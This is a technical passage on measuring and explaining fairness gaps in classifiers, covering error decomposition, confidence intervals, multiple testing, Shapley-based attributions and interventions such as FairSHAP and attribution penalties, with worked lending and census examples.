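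One method estimated the noise at 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women. Part of this difference probably comes from base rates. Outside managerial jobs, 26% of men and 9% of women earned more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong much less often for women. Among managers and executives, however, the model wrongly predicted a low income for 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help there.

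In a study of 25,879 intensive care patients, the error rate in predicting death among cancer patients ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups. Hispanic and black patients had similar death rates overall (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates, so base rates could not explain that difference. For book reviews, the estimates suggested that sampling more books by authors of the less represented gender might remove the gap.

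Resampling the training data gives an estimate of variance, but noise and bias are much harder to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that both depend on the best possible classifier, which is typically unavailable. Chen and colleagues instead fit a curve to the error rate as the training set grows and estimate where it levels off. The error at that level combines noise and bias, so the curve can show that more examples will not help, but not whether the developer needs new features or a better model.

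### Changing one attribute of a face

If the inputs are images, a researcher can change one attribute and see whether the errors change. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind on programs that classify faces as male or female. An audit of commercial systems, using photographs of members of parliament, had found the most errors for dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers and found the same pattern on similar photographs.

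They then used an image generator to create 1,000 sets of eight faces, varying skin colour, hair length and gender within each set. Human annotators recorded how each face looked, and their answers served as the correct labels. The researchers removed images that were unrealistic, ambiguous or of children, and analyzed the remaining 5,335 faces. Gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects on errors, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

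Hair length probably explains the conflict. Few of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, and both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. The apparent effect of skin colour was therefore mostly due to different proportions of short-haired women in the two groups. The remedy would be to add more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, rather than more dark-skinned women.

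The original gap may still be real. If dark-skinned women more often have short hair, a classifier that fails on short hair will misclassify them more often. The experiment was also imperfect, because the generator tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair and earrings when it made dark-skinned faces look female. The earrings could have made those women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin colour.

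### Accents, recordings and grammar

Researchers have since applied the same idea to speech and language models. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) used a speech generator to produce 28,800 recordings of 120 texts, in ten styles and 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. Every voice read the same texts in the same styles, so differences in content could not cause a gap. In ten openly available speech models, outputs differed more between groups when a model's internal representation mixed information about the voice with information about the words. Two closed models showed signs of the same problem. But a single program generated all the voices, so some of these differences may come from how well it imitates each accent.

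Ordinary recordings rarely allow such a clean comparison. In *Voice of India* (2026), a test of speech recognition in India, Gemini 3 Pro got 13.4% of words wrong in the quarter of recordings with the best sound and 23.4% in the quarter with the worst. Suppose 60% of one group's recordings and 40% of another's had the worst sound, and the rest had the best. The groups' error rates would then differ by two percentage points even if the model were equally accurate for both groups at the same sound quality. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found more errors for speakers aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group in one data set. The paper attributes this to a poor balance of speakers, since there is no obvious reason why that group should be harder to understand.

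Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the causal path method, traced a loss of accuracy to individual grammar rules in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They rewrote multiple-choice questions in six dialects of English and gave them to GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, all of which are old by late 2026. On one general knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 71.5% in standard American English and 68.7% in Singaporean English. It got 11.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly wrong after the rewriting. That figure exaggerates the harm because it ignores questions the model got right only after the rewriting.

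They then applied one rule at a time. Three rules stood out: using "it" for "there" ("is it a difference" instead of "is there a difference"), dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On the questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone caused at least 45% of the full dialect's loss. In the three American dialects they analyzed this way, the share was 64% to 85%.

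A rule's effect on the whole gap also depends on how often it applies. Using "it" for "there" lowered accuracy by 3.11 percentage points but applied to only about 5% of the questions, so it lowered overall accuracy by about 0.16 points. Leaving out prepositions, a feature of Singaporean English, lowered accuracy by 1.22 points but applied to about 86% of the questions, for an overall effect of about 1.05 points. A developer trying to reduce the total gap for Singaporean English should probably start with prepositions.

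The combined effect of several rules also differs from the sum of their separate effects. On questions where three Singaporean rules applied, the separate losses were 0.49, 0.34 and 0.38 points, a total of 1.21, but the loss from all three together was 2.00. On questions that the models had first answered correctly, the loss from two of the rules together was 4.72 points, less than the 5.74 obtained by adding their separate losses. Giving each rule a single share of the loss would require dividing these joint effects among the rules, as Shapley values do.

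### Shifts in the average prediction

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) also compares two populations, but it explains a change in a model's average prediction rather than in its accuracy. The method uses a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. For a loan model, these might be whether an applicant has a job and, if so, whether they earn less than $50,000. The average prediction depends on the share of people who answer yes to each question. The method replaces these shares with the second population's, a few at a time, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the average prediction among the shares.

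In one example, a single decision tree predicted house prices that were on average $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of this difference came from high-income areas having a larger share of houses with over six rooms and, among those houses, a smaller share with more than one bedroom. For other models, the method approximates the model with one tree and reports how much of the change remains unexplained. For a model of 100 trees that predicted breast cancer, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change, depending on the tree, and the method used the tree that left the least unexplained.

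The method would split the demographic parity gap in scores into parts if it were applied to two demographic groups. It would not reveal an accuracy gap, because it does not use the true labels. With labels, one could replace each prediction with a record of whether it was wrong, and the method would become a version of Kitagawa's. A tree that separated the lender's easy and hard cases would attribute 0.075 of the difference in error rates to the groups' different mixes of cases and leave 0.035 unexplained. Choosing the tree with the smallest unexplained part would then be a mistake, because that part could be a real difference in outcomes.

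## How precisely can gaps and contributions be estimated?

A gap measured on a sample of people usually differs from the classifier's gap in the whole population. Estimates of each feature's contribution to the gap also have this error, and the methods used to calculate them add more.

### How many people a gap depends on

The precision of an equal opportunity gap depends on how many people in each group would repay, because the calculation uses nobody else. Suppose a lender approves 320 of the 400 repayers in group 1 and 42 of the 60 in group 0. The true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70, so the gap is 0.10. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is:

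SE = √[TPR₁(1−TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₀(1−TPR₀)/n₀]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of repayers, so the standard error is √(0.0004 + 0.0035) = 0.062. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.02 to 0.22. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and with a gap twice the estimate.

Nine tenths of the variance comes from group 0, the smaller group. Doubling the number of repayers in group 0 would lower the standard error to 0.046, while doubling the number in group 1 would lower it only to 0.061.

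The precision of the false positive rate gap depends in the same way on the number of defaulters, and that of the accuracy gap on the total number of applicants. For the original lender, with 100 applicants in each group, the interval is 0.02 to 0.38 for the true positive rate gap of 0.20, −0.07 to 0.27 for the false positive rate gap of 0.10, and −0.08 to 0.16 for the accuracy gap of 0.04. Only the true positive rate gap is clearly different from zero.

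An auditor can also calculate in advance how many people are needed to detect a gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70, the auditor needs about 290 repayers in each group, and for rates of 0.80 and 0.78, about 6,500. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes using this number to measure bias, so that a classifier counts as more biased if fewer people are needed to detect the gap. By this measure, a classifier with rates of 0.95 and 0.85 (about 140 people per group) is much more biased than one with rates of 0.55 and 0.45 (about 390), although both gaps are 0.10.

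In many audits, any gap above a fixed threshold counts as unfair, regardless of sample size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, tested a threshold of 0.1 for demographic parity on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, but the confidence intervals never gave enough evidence of a violation. In the Adult census data, one large group had a statistically significant gap that was too small to exceed the threshold.

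The standard error formula is unreliable when counts are small, so Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method if any of the four counts (favourable and unfavourable decisions in each group) is below 30. This method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, draws many sets of rates that fit the data, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. It would apply here because the lender refused only 18 repayers in group 0. It gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.23, which leads to the same conclusion.

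Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for a disadvantage to be detectable, even if all of them are refused. Failing to find a gap in a smaller group does not show whether the classifier is fair to it.

### Why absolute gaps come out too large

Random errors in a signed gap average out to zero over many samples, but errors in an absolute gap do not. Suppose the true positive rate is really 0.80 in both groups, again with 400 and 60 repayers. The signed gap will be positive in some samples and negative in others, with a standard error of 0.055. The absolute gap is never negative, so an auditor who reports it should expect to find, on average, a gap of 0.055 × √(2/π) = 0.044 where none exists. The bias is much smaller when the true gap is large. If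 the rates were really 0.80 and 0.70, the absolute gap would average 0.103 instead of 0.10.

Taking a maximum makes the problem worse. If the false positive rate gap were also truly zero, with the same standard error, the larger of the two estimated absolute gaps would average about 0.06. With ten groups of 50 repayers each, all with a true rate of 0.80, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 0.17 on average.

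Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that all the common summaries of differences between groups have this upward bias. They correct it for one summary, the variance of the rates across groups. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so they subtract an estimate of the second part:

Corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

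For the lender with rates of 0.80 and 0.70, the observed variance is 0.005 and the average squared standard error is (0.0004 + 0.0035)/2 = 0.00195. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected variance of 0.00305, which corresponds to a gap of 0.078 instead of the observed 0.10. If a corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

A confidence interval for this variance needs a further correction. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed people, with replacement, and repeats the calculation on each. The observed rates already contain random error, and resampling adds about as much again, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the original correction from each resampled variance. In simulations with 5,000 people in 100 groups that all had the same true rate, 95% bootstrap intervals with no correction or a single correction never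 contained the true variance of zero. With the double correction, more than 99% of the intervals contained it.

The correction changed the conclusion on the Adult data, where the oldest of eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test set. The true positive rate appeared to vary significantly by race and age before the correction, but the corrected intervals included zero. The uncorrected result was almost bound to look significant, because a variance is positive unless every group has exactly the same rate. Some auditors avoid the problem by leaving out small groups, but Lum and colleagues point out that this excludes people who may already be marginalized.

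The bias is another reason to divide signed gaps among features, because dividing an absolute gap partly assigns random error to features such as income or age.

### What more computation can fix

The number of coalitions in an exact Shapley calculation doubles with each added feature, so 37 features have about 137 billion. Sampling coalitions or feature orders instead adds simulation error.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, calculate how this error combines with the error from sampling people. For n people and m sampled coalitions, the variance of a feature's share is approximately:

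Variance = V_people/n + V_coalitions/m

They divide a model's predictive performance rather than a gap. The same reasoning should apply to a gap, because it also depends on a sample of people and a set of coalitions.

Suppose the estimate of income's contribution has a standard error of 0.03 from sampling people, and the amount income adds to the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 across feature orders. With 100 random orders, the simulation error is 0.05/√100 = 0.005 and the total standard error is 0.0304. With 10,000 orders, the total falls only to 0.0300. Halving the total standard error would take about four times as many people.

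Williamson and Feng applied their method to 4,000 intensive care records with 37 features. They needed only 119 different coalitions, because their sampling favours very small and very large ones and often draws the same one again. The calculation took two hours, but the confidence intervals were still wide.

Simulation error is easy to overlook because it shifts credit between features without changing the total, which equals the gap for every order of the features. Repeating the calculation with different random orders reveals the error.

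The functions that analysts fit for the conditional rule and the causal path method are another source of error. If savings stop rising with income above some level but the analyst fits a straight line, adding more orders or more people will not correct the mistake. A flexible function can improve with more data, but the intervals of Williamson and Feng assume that the error of each fitted function more than halves when the data grows sixteenfold. The corrected estimates of Feng and colleagues relax this kind of requirement for accuracy gaps.

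| Source of error | More computation | More people |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of people | No effect | Reduces it |
| Sampled orders or coalitions | Reduces it | No effect |
| Fitted functions | Helps if it allows a better function | Helps if the function is flexible enough |
| Wrong causal graph or biased labels | No effect | No effect |

### The bootstrap and the asymptotic test

Intervals for a contribution commonly come from the bootstrap or from a large-sample formula. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared the two for their two-stage method on the census data. Their asymptotic test divides a feature's contribution to the gap by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The standard error estimate has to account for related errors among the models trained on different sets of features, since they all make decisions about the same people. Bénesse and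 colleagues prove a similar large-sample result for their variance-based measures of influence.

The table shows both intervals for the Shapley contributions to the 0.24 gap in true positive rate between men and women, converted to the scale of the gap.

| Feature | Contribution | Asymptotic 95% interval | Bootstrap 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Weekly hours | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
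| Education | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Marital status | −0.15 | −0.22 to −0.08 | −0.19 to −0.11 |

Under the Shapley value, the asymptotic test and the bootstrap agree about the significance of age, hours and marital status, but they disagree about education. Education is significant under only one of the five sharing rules with the asymptotic test and under four with the bootstrap, so a majority vote across the rules would give opposite answers. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, who use such a vote, nevertheless conclude that the methods agree about which features are significant.

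They attribute the differences for education mainly to the small number of high-earning women, but both methods use the same women. The asymptotic intervals in the table are about twice as wide as the bootstrap ones, which is surprising for samples of this size. One of the calculations may not handle the related errors correctly. The bootstrap accounts for them automatically if it resamples whole people, so it seems the safer choice until someone explains the difference.

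The reported interval for the gap itself, 0.20 to 0.28, has a smaller problem. It matches a formula that assumes men and women have the same true positive rate. That assumption is appropriate for testing whether a gap exists, but not for estimating its size. Using each group's own rate gives 0.20 to 0.29.

The asymptotic test took about 8 minutes for all five rules together, while 1,000 bootstrap samples took between 1 hour 18 minutes and 1 hour 39 minutes for each rule. The bootstrap was probably slower because of how it was programmed. Four features require only 15 trained models, and the bootstrap does not retrain them. A program that stored each model's decisions would only have to recount them for each new sample, which should take an ordinary computer minutes at most.

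Neither interval measures how much the contributions would change if the lender retrained its models. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early warning systems, reports the same limit for its own bootstrap intervals, which hold each method's learned parameters fixed. Even with those parameters fixed, one rate of 0.667 for a group of 42 people had an interval from 0.44 to 0.88. A lender that retrains its model every month should also repeat the training on resampled data.

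### Testing many features at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm, on average, for one in 20 features that contribute nothing. If an analyst tests 20 such features and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 features, a contribution would have to be about 3.0 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as statistically significant.

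Amri-Jouidel and colleagues test each feature separately at the 5% level. Their majority vote across five rules does not correct for multiple testing, because the rules are not independent. Under the Shapley value, age, hours and marital status would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four features, but education would not be, even with the narrower bootstrap interval.

Selecting the feature with the largest estimated contribution also leads to an overestimate. If 20 features contribute nothing and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.02, the largest estimate will average about 0.037. An analyst can avoid this bias by using one half of the data to choose the feature and the other half to estimate its contribution.

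The number of tests grows even faster when an auditor compares groups defined by several characteristics, such as race, sex and age together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers one procedure that bounds the disparities across a whole collection of groups and another that flags particular groups. In one application, the second procedure flags a group only if the data show a disparity above 0.05, not just above zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also lets the auditor set such a tolerance. A tolerance is sensible for contributions too, since a contribution of 0.001 will be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

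No correction works if the analyst hides some of the tests. An auditor could try several fairness measures and report only the most favourable one, so Ferrara and colleagues recommend reporting every measure tested. Auditors should also report every value function and sharing rule they try.

### What to report with a contribution

A report of a feature's contribution should include a confidence interval, the number of people in each group with the relevant label, and how many of them got each decision. It should also state the value function, the residual and, if the calculation was not exact, the number of sampled orders. For age in the census data, a report might read: "Age contributes 0.22 (95% bootstrap interval 0.20 to 0.23, with the trained models held fixed) to a true positive rate gap of 0.24. The classifier identified about 2,410 of 2,862 high-earning men and 301 of 501 high-earning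 women. The contributions are Shapley values, calculated by retraining the model for every coalition of the four features tested, and there is no residual."

The residual in an accuracy gap needs its own interval because it depends on estimated base rates and approval rates. The lender with equalized odds had a residual of 0.042 in an accuracy gap of 0.06. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval for that residual would run from about 0 to 0.09, so the lender could not tell whether the base rates explained all of the gap or almost none.

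## Does changing the largest contributors close the gap?

When a lender removes the features that contribute most to a gap, the gap may hardly change or may even grow. The contributions describe one trained model, and removing a feature usually means training another, which can get much of the same information from the remaining features.

### When a correlated feature takes over

Suppose a linear model gives the score 0.1 + 0.5 × income + 0.1 × savings, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. Repayers in group 1 average 0.7 for both features, while repayers in group 0 average 0.5 for income and 0.4 for savings. Income contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the gap in average scores and savings contribute 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, for a total gap of 0.13.

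Now the lender removes income and fits a new model to savings alone. If income rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of savings, the new coefficient is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, because savings now also stand in for income. The gap becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is larger than before, even though the lender removed the feature that contributed more than three quarters of the original gap. The gap would have fallen to 0.03, as the contributions suggest, only if savings did not help predict income.

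Shapley values from the retraining rule, which fits a new model to each set of features, don't predict the effect of deleting a feature either. Suppose savings also rise by 0.8 for each unit of income. A model with income alone then has a gap of 0.116, so income adds 0.116 to the gap if it comes first and −0.02 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.048, but deleting income removes only the −0.02, so the gap would rise by 0.02. An analyst who has calculated these values has already trained the model without income and can look up its gap.

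In *FairSHAP*, Bian (2025) deleted race or sex from five real data sets and retrained a model made of boosted decision trees. The equal opportunity gap grew in three of the seven tests and shrank in four. In the COMPAS data, deleting race widened the gap from 0.144 to 0.202, while deleting sex narrowed the gap between men and women from 0.124 to 0.084. Deleting race may have widened the gap because the original model used race partly to offset the effects of other features.

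### Giving everyone the same value

A lender can enter the same value of one feature for every applicant instead of retraining the model. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, use this method to find the features that contribute to a gap.

The first step is to test whether the gap could be due to chance. The original lender approved 48 of 60 repayers in group 1 and 24 of 40 in group 0, or 72% overall. If both groups had that rate, the expected numbers of approvals would be 43.2 and 28.8. The test squares the difference between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for approvals and refusals in both groups. The total of 4.76 is above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the test rejects equal opportunity. Adding the same calculation for defaulters gives 6.08, just above the cutoff of 5.99 for equalized odds.

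The analyst next changes a feature to see how the test result changes. For age, the analyst sets every applicant's age to 25, reruns the model and repeats the test, then does the same for each age up to 62. A graph of the results is called a fairness partial dependence plot. If any value brings the result below the cutoff, Hurlin and colleagues call the feature a candidate variable.

One study tested models for gender discrimination using a database of retail borrowers. The tests rejected the hypothesis of fairness when gender was an input. Without gender, most of the models passed on every measure, but some highly non-linear ones still failed at least one. Giving every borrower the same value of one candidate variable could be enough to make a model pass while preserving its overall predictive performance. This gave a better trade-off between fairness and performance than methods that re-estimated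 the model.

Some of the candidate variables were only weakly correlated with gender and default. Hurlin and colleagues explain that several features, such as income, sector and employment history, can together reveal gender, and that holding one of them constant breaks the combination. Changing a feature can therefore be useful even if it looks unimportant by itself. This depends on not retraining the model, since a retrained model could learn another combination.

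A model can still pass the test when a gap remains. If the original lender held one feature at a fixed value and then approved 45 of the 60 repayers in group 1 and 26 of the 40 in group 0, the test result would fall to 1.2, but there would still be a gap of 0.10. Trying 38 ages also makes it more likely that one of them will pass by chance. A value so favourable that the model approves everybody will always pass. Hurlin and colleagues deal with this last problem by comparing the versions that pass and discarding any that another version beats on both fairness and performance.

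### Trading accuracy for a smaller gap

Pan and colleagues use the contributions of causal paths to decide which paths a model should keep. They divide the model's expected accuracy among the paths in the same way as the gap, then look for the set of paths that minimizes:

weight × |sum of gap contributions| − sum of accuracy contributions

The weight is how much accuracy the lender would give up to reduce the gap by one unit. The procedure starts with all the paths and drops them one at a time. Along each dropped path, the model receives a randomly drawn group instead of the person's own group.

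With a weight of 0.1, Pan and colleagues report that the procedure kept two paths in the nutrition survey, where the model predicts survival. The path through economic status contributes 0.0324 to the racial gap and 0.0039 to accuracy, which is more than 0.1 × 0.0324 and so justifies keeping it. The path through blood cell counts contributes less than 0.0001 to accuracy, but it contributes −0.0082 to the gap and so offsets part of the first path. Pan and colleagues admit that keeping two opposing paths may seem odd, and call it a limitation of treating disparity as a single number. (By their published figures, the procedure should also have kept a path through blood protein, which contributes 0.0032 to accuracy and only 0.0077 to the gap. Either the figures or the reported selection must be slightly wrong, but the blood cell path would stay in both cases.)

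The accuracy contributions also show where closing a gap would greatly reduce accuracy. In the Adult census data, the path from sex through marital status contributes 0.116 to the gap and 0.034 to accuracy. In COMPAS, the path from race through age contributes 0.109 to the gap but only 0.010 to accuracy. Dropping the marital status path therefore lowers accuracy about three times as much, per unit of gap removed, as dropping the age path. The results are consistent with this. Path selection did better than two established methods on COMPAS and the nutrition survey, while on Adult both the gap and the accuracy fell noticeably. All of these results are for demographic parity, so they don't show how well path selection would work for error rates.

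Begley and colleagues did test equalized odds. They leave the original model unchanged and train a second network to correct it by raising or lowering each person's log-odds. For example, a correction of −0.4 changes a score of 0.50 to 0.40. The developer can train the correction with existing fairness methods. Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's contribution in the original model plus its contribution in the correction equals its contribution in the corrected model. The table shows the best accuracy they found at two limits on the equalized odds difference, a single number that summarizes both gaps.

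| Data | Training method | Difference up to 0.1 | Difference up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Correction to existing model | 85.43% | 84.21% |
| Adult | New model, same fairness method | 85.32% | 84.18% |
| COMPAS | Correction to existing model | 74.43% | 73.39% |
| COMPAS | New model, same fairness method | 75.19% | 73.86% |

Tightening the limit lowered the corrected models' accuracy by about one percentage point on each data set. The true drop may be a little different, because Begley and colleagues picked the results that were most accurate on the test data. The corrected models were no more accurate than new models, but they were more stable with one of the fairness methods. When that method was used to bring the difference on Adult below 0.01, the new model gave everyone the same prediction and was 75.43% accurate, while the corrected model was 83.53% accurate.

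These corrections do not use the attributions, which only describe their effects. The attributions show that a correction can reduce a gap without removing its original sources. In an example for demographic parity on the Adult dataset, the corrected model still favoured men through marital status and other features, but opposite contributions from sex and relationship almost exactly offset this.

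### Editing the training data

Bian's own method, FairSHAP, uses attributions to decide which training data to change. It targets the amount by which a person's score changes when one switches only their recorded sex or race. The method has four steps:

1. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label.
2. Use Shapley values to divide the change in score among the person's features, with the matched person supplying the values of absent features.
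3. If a feature's share is at least 0.05, replace the person's value with the matched person's.
4. Train a new model on the edited data.

| Data (protected attribute) | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (sex) | 0.129 → 0.113 | 0.051 → 0.030 | 66.5% → 66.3% |
| COMPAS (sex) | 0.124 → 0.099 | 0.155 → 0.133 | 67.0% → 66.1% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.144 → 0.157 | 0.144 → 0.134 | 66.9% → 66.3% |
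| Adult (sex) | 0.074 → 0.039 | 0.181 → 0.156 | 87.2% → 86.9% |
| Adult (race) | 0.081 → 0.029 | 0.103 → 0.085 | 87.2% → 87.2% |
| Census income (sex) | 0.0012 → 0.0006 | 0.0012 → 0.0008 | 93.8% → 93.8% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 0.035 → 0.022 | 0.034 → 0.031 | 81.4% → 81.5% |

The demographic parity gap fell in all seven tests and the equal opportunity gap in six, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But only the equal opportunity results for Adult are convincing. In those two tests, the gap fell by about half for sex and nearly two thirds for race, although Bian had changed less than 0.2% of the training values. In the other five tests, the change in the equal opportunity gap was smaller than the gap's typical variation across the five test samples.

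Bian also tested whether the attributions caused the improvement. Replacing about as many randomly chosen values with those of matched people left the equal opportunity gap for sex on Adult at 0.076, so choosing the values by their Shapley shares helped. In the German credit data, however, replacing values completely at random gave a gap of 0.097, smaller than FairSHAP's 0.113.

The theory behind the method supports demographic parity more than equal opportunity. Bian proves an upper limit on the demographic parity gap that falls as scores become less sensitive to switching sex or race. But a gap can grow while its upper limit falls. On the Adult dataset, a rival method that removes correlations with sex from the other features made the model completely insensitive to switching sex. The demographic parity gap still rose from 0.181 to 0.182, and the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.074 to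 0.096.

### Penalizing differences in attributions

Another approach is to penalize a model during training if its features contribute differently for the two groups. The gap in average scores is the sum of these differences, so if each one is close to zero, the gap must be too. A penalty on the gap alone allows large contributions that cancel each other out.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, build a penalty from integrated gradients. This technique moves in small steps from a reference point to a person's features and credits each feature with the changes in log-odds it causes along the way. They explain each person's score twice, once relative to the average member of group 1 with the same label and once relative to the average member of group 0. They rescale both explanations to the same length and penalize the difference between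 them.

In a linear model, before rescaling, a feature's two explanations differ by its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. This difference is the feature's contribution to the gap among people with that label. In a linear lending model where income contributed +0.10 and job time contributed −0.06, the gap was only 0.04, but this kind of penalty would respond to both contributions.

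The table compares ordinary training with Popoola and Sheppard's full method. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Popoola and Sheppard report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and makes few false positives.

| Data | Error-rate gap | F1 | Difference in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
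| German credit | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.190 → 0.066 |
| COMPAS | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.193 → 0.034 |
| Adult | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.191 → 0.054 |
| Bank marketing | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.169 → 0.057 |

The explanations became much more alike in all four data sets, but the error-rate gap fell substantially only in the German credit data, which cover just 1,000 people. Even that drop may not be due to the attribution penalty, because the full method also penalizes the error-rate gap directly. When Popoola and Sheppard tested the penalties separately on COMPAS, the gap was 0.017 with either penalty alone, with both and with neither. But the reported F1 of 0.967 is implausibly high for predicting reoffending, where other models in this literature are right about 65% to 75% of the time. One of the features probably reveals the outcome, so the COMPAS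 results are weak evidence about either penalty.

Across 140 training runs covering all the methods and data sets, differences in the size of the error-rate gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much the explanations differed, so making explanations alike is evidently a different task from making error rates alike. A method designed to equalize error rates reduced the gap on Adult to 0.061 but lowered F1 to 0.627.

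Özbulak and colleagues report better results for error rates. They trained 960 versions of their skin cancer and glaucoma networks to compare a penalty on score gaps alone with a penalty on both the gaps and the separate contributions. For each approach, they picked the version with the smallest equalized odds difference among those with nearly full accuracy.

Adding the attribution penalty reduced this difference from 5.5–6.0 percentage points to 3.7–4.2 for skin cancer, and from 7.2–8.3 to 6.1–7.2 for glaucoma. These are relative reductions of 9.0% to 38.7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose or fell by at most 0.40 points. The sum of the absolute contributions fell by 42.5% to 82.0%, and the cancellation ratio also fell.

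The improvement in error rates is probably smaller than it looks. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths of each score penalty but 25 combinations of the two penalties, and they chose the best versions using the test data. Trying more versions makes it easier to find a small gap by luck. If all the versions had the same true gap and independent random errors of one percentage point, the best of 25 would look about 0.8 points better than the best of five. The measured improvements were between 0.7 and 2.3 points. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of attempts and test the chosen versions on new data.

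### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A gap can shrink without making anyone better off, which critics call levelling down. The original lender could close its equal opportunity gap without giving any more loans to group 0. Refusing 12 more repayers in group 1 would lower that group's true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.60, the same as group 0's. If the lender also refused the 12 defaulters in group 1 that it used to approve, its accuracy for that group would still be 76%.

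Amri-Jouidel and colleagues contrast income, which helps both sexes but men more, with marital status, which helps men and hurts women. They suggest that someone who wants to reduce unfairness without harming the disadvantaged group may prefer to reduce the role of marital status. For example, suppose men's and women's approval rates start at 0.60 and 0.40. Reducing the role of income might change them to 0.45 and 0.35, while reducing the role of marital status might change them to 0.55 and 0.45. Both changes shrink the gap to 0.10, but the first lowers women's approval rate and the second raises it.

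In the census results, none of the four features lowers the women's true positive rate, so there is no easy choice of which one to change. Age, the largest contributor to the gap, mainly helps the classifier find high-earning men. Reducing its role would probably narrow the gap by making the classifier miss more of those men, with no benefit to women. Adding a feature that helps the classifier identify high-earning women would be more useful to them.

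The published tests of these interventions mostly don't answer the question. The main results of Begley, Bian, Popoola and Sheppard, and Özbulak and their colleagues give the size of the gap and the model's overall performance, but not the rates in each group. As the lender's example shows, stable accuracy does not rule out levelling down. To tell whether the disadvantaged group gained, an auditor needs both groups' true positive and false positive rates before and after the change.

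When a lender gives everyone the same value of a feature, the value it chooses can raise or lower scores. In the model based on income and savings, people who repay have an average score of 0.52 in group 1 and 0.39 in group 0. Setting everyone's income to 0.3 changes these averages to 0.32 and 0.29, while setting it to 0.9 changes them to 0.62 and 0.59. Both values narrow the gap from 0.13 to 0.03, but the lower one reduces both groups' averages and the higher one raises them. The higher value also raises the scores of people who will default, and approval is not always good for them. Hurlin and colleagues warn that forcing equal approval rates could cause more defaults in the protected group, and that a default is likely to harm a borrower far more than a refusal.
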